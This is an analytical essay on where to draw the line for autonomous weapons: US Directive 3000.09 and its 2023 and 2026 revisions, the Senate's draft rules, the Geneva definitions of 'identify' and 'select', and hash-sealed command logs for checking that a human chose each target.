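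Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) replies that autonomy is most dangerous in the same conditions that make it useful. Machine-learning systems can fail without warning in surroundings unlike their training data, and under jamming no human can stop them. This reply is strong for a drone over unfamiliar towns but weaker for a missile over open sea, where less can cause it to fail and there are fewer civilians to hit.

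The need for speed is a less persuasive objection to the limit than jamming. Under the limit, a computer can already time shots, redistribute weapons and correct their flight faster than any person could. Defence against an incoming missile may require giving the machine more latitude, but a narrow exception would be enough, without freedom to search for targets. In an offensive, a few seconds of human thought will often add little to the minutes a drone spends flying.

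Faster attacks may also make both sides less safe. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) cites Altmann's argument that rapid action and reaction would create "strong pressures for fast attack" if both opponents had autonomous weapons. Either side might then fire on a false alarm for fear of losing its weapons if it waited. *Stepping back from the brink* accepts that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up but judges that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. That judgment is plausible for weapons that search for targets in populated areas, but a navy defending an island against an invasion fleet could reasonably disagree.

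### A switch in the software

Other critics think the limit would permit too much. A weapon that can recognise, track and rank targets but waits for a human to say "Go" already has nearly everything it needs to attack without that command. Gubrud and Altmann concede that converting it to do so could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and they think inspectors could hardly ever prove that no such switch existed.

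They reply that an army would still have to develop and test a fully autonomous weapon before relying on it. Large tests would be hard to hide, especially if a treaty banned them. This argument is most convincing for complex weapons that must distinguish enemy vehicles from civilian ones and cooperate in large groups. A commander would be reckless to activate an untested mode near friendly troops.

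The difficulty of testing gives the least protection against the most indiscriminate weapons. Software that attacks everything needs less testing because it does not have to tell a soldier from a civilian. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a one-off battlefield test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The operators sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and the drones killed two Russian soldiers.

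A limit can be useful even when weapons are easy to convert. American law restricts machine guns more tightly than semi-automatic guns, although a small part can make many semi-automatic guns fire continuously. The law treats that part as a machine gun. Illegal conversion parts have spread anyway, but the law lets police act against the people who make and carry them. A ban on letting machines select targets could likewise cover the software and the testing as well as the finished weapon.

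Designers can also make conversion harder. A drone that has no library of target types and can follow an object only after a person marks it would need new software before it could search for tanks. One that already identifies and ranks tanks might need only a changed setting. Keeping search and classification out of weapons that do not need them would protect against misuse in the field, though less against a government that could write and install the missing software.

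Easy conversion also weakens the objection that the limit would put a state at a military disadvantage. A state that could lift the limit with a software update on the first day of a war would give up little by accepting it in peacetime. For the same reason, rivals would have little reason to trust that state without records proving that a human chose each target.

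## How rules draw the line and how compliance could be checked

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons yet, so armies decide for themselves where executing an attack ends and selecting a target begins. The most detailed public policy is probably the US military's Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026. Governments meeting in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing wording that could apply to every army. Compliance with any such rule is hard to check, because a software change can turn a weapon that waits for a human's choice into one that does not.

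### What the American directive leaves to the machine

The Department of Defense lets a semi-autonomous weapon perform certain "engagement-related functions". Before the operator selects any targets, the weapon may acquire, track and identify potential ones and point them out. Once the operator has selected targets, it may prioritize them, time the shot and home in. The 2012 list of functions is the same, including the words "timing of when to fire". A SMASH sight, software that assigns missiles to targets on an approved list, and a drone that follows a marked SUV all fit within these limits.

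One condition applies to the whole list. In the 2012 version, the condition was that "human control is retained over the decision to select" targets. The 2023 version changed "human control" to "operator control", but both versions define an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

The list is also open-ended ("including, but not limited to"), so a designer could add other functions, such as firing again after a miss, as long as an operator had selected the target. The condition doesn't limit how long ago the operator made that selection. The marksman's hostage gets only indirect protection, because a computer may time the shot, and harm to the hostage counts as an "unintended engagement" only if it amounts to an unacceptable level of collateral damage.

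Autonomous weapons do not have to meet the condition on target selection. Like semi-autonomous weapons, they must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the directive does not define. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the surroundings. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, who takes the phrase to mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who studies an area and then releases a weapon to search for targets there could meet that requirement.

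In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, however, a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may describe what American forces do, but Horowitz points out that the directive does not require it.

### What changed in 2023

The 2023 version kept the structure of the 2012 one, but several changes affect what a machine may do without special permission:

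| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | They "ensure" that weapons work as expected | They "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons do |
| What supervised defensive weapons may attack | Anything, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| What they may defend without senior review | Crewed bases and vehicles | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations |
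| Loss of communications | A separate rule for weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |
| Urgent waivers | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

The first change makes the wording more accurate, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in battle. The 2023 glossary adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

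The last change probably has little effect, because another paragraph separately requires lawyers to review every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

The 2023 version also adds a requirement that the controls clearly indicate "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform". Such a rule might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers made ready in 2003 without expecting them to fire.

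### When the radio link fails

The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, after "degraded or lost communications", they would attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone that lost contact with its operator could finish its attack on a tank the operator had marked, but it could not find and attack another.

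The 2023 version omits that sentence. Under either version, a drone that picks a new tank after losing contact still doesn't qualify as semi-autonomous, because no operator selected that tank, so its designers would normally need senior approval. However, both versions define a semi-autonomous weapon by what people intend it to do, and only the 2012 version also required a design that prevented the drone from selecting a new target. Under the 2023 wording, a manufacturer could leave search software in the drone and maintain that nobody intends to use it.

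A more general rule covers part of the gap by requiring a weapon to stop or request an operator's input if it cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area. A jammed drone cannot request input, so it must stop. But the rule does not prevent a drone from attacking the wrong tank within that time and area. The Pentagon could restore the old sentence with little difficulty, since American designers worked under it for ten years.

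### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before development, the three officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" accounts for risks to non-targets.

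The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

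A guided missile that a pilot fires at one tracked aircraft is therefore exempt from the review, and so is a Phalanx that protects a frigate. A new American weapon that worked like the Harpy would need the review.

The exemption for uncrewed vessels is new and surprisingly loose. A gun on a crewed ship is exempt from senior review only if it intercepts "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the exemption for uncrewed vessels omits this condition. Read literally, it would let the navy field a drone boat that fires by itself at a slow approaching vessel, without senior review, as long as an operator was supervising and could stop it. The navy would still have to test the boat and have lawyers review it. The exemption covers only materiel targets, but an approaching vessel counts as materiel even if it has a crew, so people could still be killed. The exemption seems unjustified when an officer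 has time to decide.

The American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover mines. The US Navy classed CAPTOR, a moored torpedo that released itself when it detected the sound of a submarine, as a mine. A successor classed the same way could find and attack submarines by itself for months without falling under the directive.

An approved weapon may need a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it against different targets or in different surroundings. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in urgent cases. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the department must now notify Congress in writing within 30 days of a waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It must also report each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

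The public learns much less, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The directive contains a procedure for authorising fully autonomous offensive weapons, so Just Security goes too far when it calls it a natural reading of the directive that the US military does not currently authorise them. Just Security itself notes that the Pentagon has never directly said that it is not deploying such weapons.

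### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. Congress may know more, since a law from the 2024 budget year requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

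The memorandum does not specify where to draw the line. It orders yearly reviews and calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but does not mention target selection. Its general policy could support either a looser or a stricter directive. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also ensure that AI is controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied this definition to each weapon separately, a fire-and-forget missile without a data link would not meet it.

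Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon will give more weight to speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memorandum in which Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth declares that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The Pentagon therefore seems more likely to shorten the reviews than to tighten the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

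Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the department had analysed the risks of such a quick rewrite. He is worried about accidents and also about enemies, who might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting civilians in an allied country. That country could then stop American forces from using its bases or airspace, so an enemy could gain from a wrong target selection even if the US Air Force lost no aircraft.

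Just Security recommends that the revision address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. The directive's categories apply to individual weapons, which makes them hard to apply when another system selects the targets. Suppose that planning software picks six tanks and sends each tank's position to a separate missile. The missiles do not meet the definition of semi-autonomous unless a person selected those tanks, even though each missile only flies to the tank it was assigned. A revised directive could avoid this problem by applying the condition of human selection to the whole chain from sensor to missile.

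### What the Senate committee proposed

On 10 June 2026, five days after the president's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would turn much of the Pentagon's directive into law. The Pentagon could then no longer change those rules on its own. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it does not aim to stop autonomous weapons.

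The draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and partly define the phrase. Human operators must be able to supervise the systems, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. They must also receive enough data to monitor what is happening. These requirements make sense for a drone with a working link, but a missile that nobody can recall after launch could hardly meet them. Their effect would therefore depend heavily on which weapons the law covered and whether the launcher counted as part of the weapon.

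The systems would also have to keep records of "target selection data and logic". For an attack on one marked lorry, the record could be just the picture the operator saw, the mark and the command. A weapon that searches for lorries would have to record far more, including its target profile, how well each vehicle matched it and why the weapon selected one over the others. Since a missile usually destroys its computer when it hits, the launcher would have to store this information or the missile would have to transmit it before impact.

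The committee also wants a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters and the operators survive and can explain what happened. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and it is hard to see how the office could then do this well.

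For nuclear weapons, the draft forbids the use of AI or autonomy in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation". It doesn't include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. The draft would reserve the launch decision for humans but would not stop software from helping to choose the targets. This is almost the reverse of a limit under which machines may only execute attacks. The launch is by far the gravest decision, so the draft's focus on it is understandable, but a president with minutes to decide would depend heavily on targets that others, or their software, had already prepared.

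The House Armed Services Committee's draft included its own section on updating the policy for autonomous systems and a programme for reporting AI incidents. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill on 8 December 2026, so none of the Senate committee's new requirements was yet law.

### "Identify" and "select" in Geneva

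The Geneva talks take place under a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and small differences in wording have become important. Most of the proposed definitions cover weapons that act on a target without human intervention, but governments disagree about which actions should count. The ICRC's definition refers to selecting targets and applying force to them. Drafts from late 2024 were broader, covering systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target".

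Suppose the definition covered only weapons that both identify and select their targets. In the Brimstone trial, the operator had already identified five boats as an attacking formation, and the three missiles only selected which of them to hit. A government could argue that the missiles were not autonomous because a human had identified the boats. The same argument would apply to a drone that picks one soldier out of a crowd, if an officer had first identified everyone in the crowd as an enemy.

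A definition covering any weapon that identifies *or* selects targets would be too broad, because it would include weapons that attack only what a person chose. For example, a drone that loses sight of a marked truck behind smoke for one second has to identify it again, even though a human selected it. Many ordinary homing missiles recognise their targets in a similar way.

The June 2026 draft contains an exclusion that Sari wants to keep and that could solve the second problem. It applies when people determine "the specific target or group of targets", so the drone behind the smoke is clearly outside the definition, whatever it has to identify. This is the right kind of exclusion because it depends on what people decided rather than on which technical function the software performs.

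It also shifts the dispute to what counts as a "group". Unlike the American directive, the quoted words don't require a group to be discrete or rule out a category such as all tanks of one model. The word "specific" helps only if it applies to the group as well as to the single target, which the grammar leaves unclear.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, before the treaty's review conference in November. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the text would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

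The United Nations' New Agenda for Peace called in 2023 for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, according to Just Security. But with two more years of drafting, an agreed text is unlikely before late 2028, and it may well keep some ambiguous wording to win every government's support.

### Two other places to draw the line

China has drawn the line far beyond target selection. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that hunts for any tank in a valley would not fit this description if its operator could switch it off, and a Harpy would not fit because its library of radar signals stays fixed.

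Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, so China would lose very little by giving up such weapons. Its definition addresses a real danger, a machine that nobody can stop, but would leave nearly all of the weapons in this dispute unregulated.

Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that it opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. A human need not supervise the system in real time and can instead set limits on it beforehand. Under this policy, an officer could release a weapon to search a closed bay for submarines but might have to choose each target in a town. This flexibility is sensible in principle, but the military that wants to use the weapon also judges what the context requires, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

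The American rule is easier to check than the other two because it depends on an event, an operator's selection of a particular target or group. The next difficulty is finding out whether the operator made that selection.

### One drone, two modes

Inspectors cannot tell from a drone's exterior whether it waits for an operator's choice. Anduril's Altius 600 and 700, for example, could carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly wait for an operator's approval. Just Security reports that they can also coordinate as a group through the company's Lattice software, and that Anduril has advertised them as having an "operator on the loop", meaning someone who only watches but can step in.

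The two modes differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. With an operator on the loop, the drone finds a tank and attacks unless the operator stops it. If the operator has to approve the attack, the drone finds the tank and circles until it receives a command or runs out of fuel. Jamming the radio therefore prevents an attack that needs approval, but a drone with an operator on the loop can still attack, and the operator can no longer stop it.

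Under the American directive, the first mode makes the Altius an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Such weapons skip senior review only for certain defensive tasks, which do not include sending an attack drone to hunt tanks. In the second mode it is semi-autonomous and exempt. The directive requires a review for weapons with both modes, but its wording leaves a loophole. The exemption covers weapons without any mode "in which they are intended to function" autonomously, while the test in the flow chart at the end is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. A drone with a working autonomous mode that nobody plans to use might therefore avoid review under the flow chart. Officials would do better to check what the software can do once someone changes a setting.

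The evidence about how armies operate the Altius is thin because it comes from the company. Just Security attributes the restriction to both the system's design and standard procedure. If the design prevents the drone from firing without a signed command, it offers more protection than a procedure, which a soldier in the field could ignore. The manufacturer could still supply different software.

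Inspecting the software before a war would be of limited help, because few governments would let foreigners read their weapons' code, and an army could show inspectors one version and load another afterwards. Checking what the weapon did is more promising, because only an attack in the second mode needs a command.

### A sealed record of the command

To check for that command to attack, Gubrud and Altmann propose that the army log it, seal the log with a hash and a time stamp, and later match the log to the firing. The army could keep the log secret unless investigators had a reason to ask for it.

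Suppose an operator marks a lorry at 14:03:10 and orders the attack at 14:03:12. The control station saves a file with the picture on the screen, the marked object, the command, the operator's identity and the times. It then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every part of the file. Changing one digit in the file produces a completely different string. A common type of hash has 256 bits, so the chance that a different file happens to have the same one is:

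1 ÷ 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1 in 10⁷⁷

With a sound hash function, nobody can deliberately construct a matching file in any practical amount of time either.

The control station sends only the hash to an independent body, such as an office set up by the treaty, which records its arrival at 14:03:13. The launcher logs the missile's departure at 14:03:15. If someone later questions the attack, the army hands over the file, and investigators calculate the hash again. If it matches the one the office received, the file has not changed since two seconds before the launch. Investigators can then compare the marked lorry with the wreck, the launch time and any track the missile sent back.

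The hash itself need not reveal anything about the attack, but a careless version could. If a file contained nothing except the second of the command and one of 1,000 target numbers, there would be only 86.4 million possibilities in a day:

86,400 seconds × 1,000 targets = 86,400,000

An ordinary computer could quickly try every possible file and find the one that produced the hash. Adding a long random number to each file prevents this. The timing of the messages could still warn an enemy, since a sudden burst would suggest that an attack was about to begin. The army could hide the burst by sending one message every minute, whether or not it had ordered an attack.

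Jamming makes the time stamp harder to get. A control station that cannot reach the outside office can include the hash of each record in the next one, forming a chain. When the link returns, the station sends the latest hash, and any later change to the records or their order can be detected. But the office can establish only that the records existed when the hash arrived. If the link was down for an hour, the army had an hour to invent the whole chain. A late time stamp is still useful, because the army may not yet know which attacks will cause a scandal, and therefore which records to falsify.

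Sealing records in a similar way would strengthen the Senate committee's proposal. The committee's draft requires records of how a weapon selected its target, but few foreign governments would trust records that only the Pentagon controls. If the records were sealed, the Pentagon could keep their contents secret and still prove later that it had not changed them.

### What a seal can and cannot prove

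Nobody could open every record of a long war, so investigators would have to take a sample. Suppose an army carried out many thousands of attacks, 5 per cent of them without a human command, and investigators checked 60 at random:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 1 per cent of attacks lacked a command, the same sample would include at least one of them about 45 per cent of the time, and investigators would need to check about 300 attacks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Either number is manageable. An army that routinely let its drones choose targets would run a large risk of being caught, though one that did it only twice in a war would probably go undetected.

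This calculation assumes that investigators can draw their sample from all the attacks. If they draw it from the army's own list, they will never find an attack that the army left out. They need to start from outside evidence of an attack, such as a crater, a piece of a drone, a satellite picture or a witness, and then ask for the matching record. A missing record would be suspicious but not conclusive, since an enemy shell could destroy a control station and its files, but such losses would be unlikely to explain many missing records.

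A seal also cannot prove that a person gave the command. Software could log in with an officer's credentials and approve each target as it appeared. A physical key that the operator has to touch or a camera on the operator's hands would make this harder, but an army that controls all the equipment could fake either. People take breaks and vary in speed, so a script that approved every target in exactly 1.4 seconds might be detected, but a more careful programmer would add random delays.

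Even an accurate record may not show that the missile hit what the operator marked. A fire-and-forget missile sends nothing back, so the record includes the image of the lorry on the operator's screen but not the missile's own sensor image just before impact. If two identical lorries were on the road, the wreck might not reveal whether the missile hit the right one. Drones that transmit their camera picture are easier to check, at least until they lose the link.

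The hardest thing to prove is that the human judged well. Suppose an officer approved a strike on a lorry that turned out to be carrying refugees. The seal on the file proves that the officer approved the strike and what was on the screen at the time, but not whether the officer looked at the picture, noticed the people in the back or simply trusted the label.

The recorded times can show that careful judgement was impossible, but not that it took place. If an officer approved 40 strikes in 80 seconds, an average of two seconds each, investigators could reasonably conclude that nobody studied the pictures. An officer who took a minute over each strike had time to study them, but may have been doing something else.

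Investigators can test whether the officer had a real chance to reject the machine's suggestion by showing the saved screens to other trained operators, though this would not establish what the officer was thinking. If most of them would have seen the refugees within ten seconds, the officer needs to explain why he or she accepted the suggestion. If none of them could, the fault probably lies with the sensor, the label or whoever decided that such a picture was enough. The test requires a record of everything on the screen, not just the command, which is a good reason to settle what the record must contain before arguing about how to seal it.
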